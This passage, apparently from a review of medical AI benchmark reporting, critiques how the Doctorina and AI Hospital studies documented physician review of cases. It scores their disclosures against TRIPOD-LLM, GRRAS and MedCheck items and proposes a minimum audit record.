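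At least two unblinded physicians affiliated with the study team reviewed each case before it entered the benchmark. They considered whether the presentation was plausible and whether the diagnosis, alternative diagnoses, tests and treatments were correct. A case became final only when the reviewers agreed that its story and reference answers were consistent.

Kozlova and colleagues cannot report how often the physicians initially agreed, because nobody kept a complete set of their separate labels from before the consensus. They rightly chose not to estimate agreement from the final labels, since two physicians who have settled every difference will appear to agree 100% of the time.

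The table compares the paper's disclosures with the relevant items.

| What the paper discloses | Relevant item | Does it meet the item? |
|---|---|---|
| All the authors belong to the company that makes Doctorina, which also funded the work | TRIPOD-LLM 14a and 14b: funding and conflicts of interest | Yes |
| The reviewers were not blinded | GRRAS: conditions in which raters worked | Partly; it does not state exactly what they saw |
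| The review covered listed topics, and items had categories such as "required" and "acceptable" | TRIPOD-LLM 8a: instructions with examples | Partly; it gives no exact questions or worked examples |
| At least two physicians reviewed each case, but their separate labels are incomplete | TRIPOD-LLM 8b: number of annotators and agreement; GRRAS: agreement with uncertainty | No; the total number of reviewers and their agreement are missing |
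| The reviewers were physicians affiliated with the team | TRIPOD-LLM 8c: background and experience | No; it gives no specialties or years of experience |
| The archive has no complete table of specialties, ages or case difficulty | TRIPOD-LLM 5b: description of the data | No |
| The archive has no freeze date, version identifier or file hash | TRIPOD-LLM 5c: dates of the data; MedCheck: version control | No |

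The paper meets the items on funding and conflicts of interest, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it. Kozlova and colleagues acknowledge that the same organisation was responsible for the cases, the scoring, the physician review and one of the systems tested. If the physicians who approved the reference treatments also helped to design Doctorina's treatment plans, Doctorina would gain points for sharing their habits. Readers can't tell whether any of them did, because the paper doesn't describe the reviewers' other work.

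Doctorina scored 54% for treatment and GPT-5 scored 38%. One possible reason for the gap is that Doctorina and the company's reviewers share habits. Another is that GPT-5's instructions did not include questioning the patient, and it averaged 0.66 exchanges per case against Doctorina's 11.85. Using reviewers from outside the company would have ruled out at least the first explanation.

The lost labels also matter for interpreting the same scores, because the 254 agreed answers don't show how often the physicians first disagreed about the treatment. If they disagreed in five cases, most of the reference treatments would look uncontroversial, at least to physicians from this company. If they disagreed in 100, many of the treatments would be matters of judgment, and a low score could mean that a model had chosen a different but reasonable plan.

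Because the hash is missing, outsiders can't confirm that the released cases are the ones the physicians approved. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. The documentation for the public release also allows the reference diagnosis to be blank where the archive did not preserve it, although the paper describes every case as having one.

The organisers could easily have kept this information by giving each reviewer a separate spreadsheet column and saving a dated copy before the reviewers discussed their differences. Kozlova and colleagues write that TRIPOD-LLM informed their reporting, but the three supplementary files do not include a completed checklist. Item 8b is most useful before a review starts, because it can prompt organisers to save labels that they can't recreate afterwards. Outside physicians could still audit a random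 sample of the released cases to estimate how many are faulty, but this wouldn't show how much the original reviewers disagreed.

### A minimum audit record

A useful audit record has to combine parts of several standards and add a few details they leave out. Neither TRIPOD-LLM nor MedCheck has an item for the time reviewers spent per case or the number of faults they found and repaired. The record below has eleven entries, and its last column gives what Fan and colleagues disclose about the AI Hospital audit, in which 47 of 50 records passed.

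| Entry | What readers can't judge without it | AI Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the cases | Which faults are likely, such as gaps in a real chart or facts invented by a model | Real Chinese records from a website; physicians removed incomplete ones, leaving 506. Number removed and dates of records not given |
| Exact questions | What "correct" meant and whether small faults counted | Three yes/no questions, printed in full, but the main text describes the answers differently |
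| Sampling plan | Whether the pass rate applies to the whole benchmark | Five random records from each of ten departments. The ten are not named |
| Reviewers' specialties and ties | Whether they could recognise the faults, and whether they had a reason to want a pass | Doctors from matching departments at two named institutions. Number, seniority and ties not given |
| What reviewers saw | Whether they worked out the answer or only raised no objection to it | The full record, including the diagnosis, rationale and treatment |
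| Time per case | Whether they had time to read the record and think about it | Not given |
| Raw labels before consensus | Where reviewers first disagreed, and which parts of the cases failed | Not given |
| Agreement, with intervals | How consistently reviewers applied the questions, and how far chance could have changed the figure | Not given. The paper doesn't state whether more than one doctor read each record |
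| Rule for disputes | Whether one doctor's objection could fail a case, or colleagues could outvote it | Not given. The all-parts rule settles only how the three answers combine |
| Faults found and repaired | Whether the pass rate describes the released cases or an earlier version | Three records failed. The faults, and what happened to the records, are not given |
| Version and date of guidelines | Whether a treatment was wrong or followed older or foreign advice | Not given |

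Five of the eleven entries are blank for AI Hospital, and most of the others are incomplete. The entry on ties concerns Tongji Medical College, one of the two institutions that supplied reviewers. It is part of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, where the paper's corresponding author works. The reviewers may not have known the author, and a shared university is a much weaker tie than a shared employer with a product to sell. Readers should still be able to learn this from the description of the audit, without checking the authors' affiliations.

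The entry on repairs also matters to anyone who uses the benchmark. The collection had 506 records before the audit, and the paper gives the same number for the finished benchmark, so the three faulty records seem to have stayed in, with or without corrections. If they weren't corrected, users who knew which ones they were could quickly remove them.

The same paper contains a better-documented review, in which three medical students answered a questionnaire to check the simulated conversations. If the first two agreed, their answer stood, and otherwise the third decided. Fan and colleagues report agreement of 99.1%, 95.6%, 99.4% and 100% for the four questions. They give no such rule or agreement figures for the doctors' review of the records behind the conversations.

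Much of the missing information may still exist. The doctors filled in their forms online, so Fan and colleagues may still have each doctor's answers, and possibly the time each form took. They could publish these without asking anyone to review a record again. If each record had only one reader, they could state that in the entries for agreement and disputes. It would be harder to find out which guidelines the doctors had in mind, because the form had no question about this.
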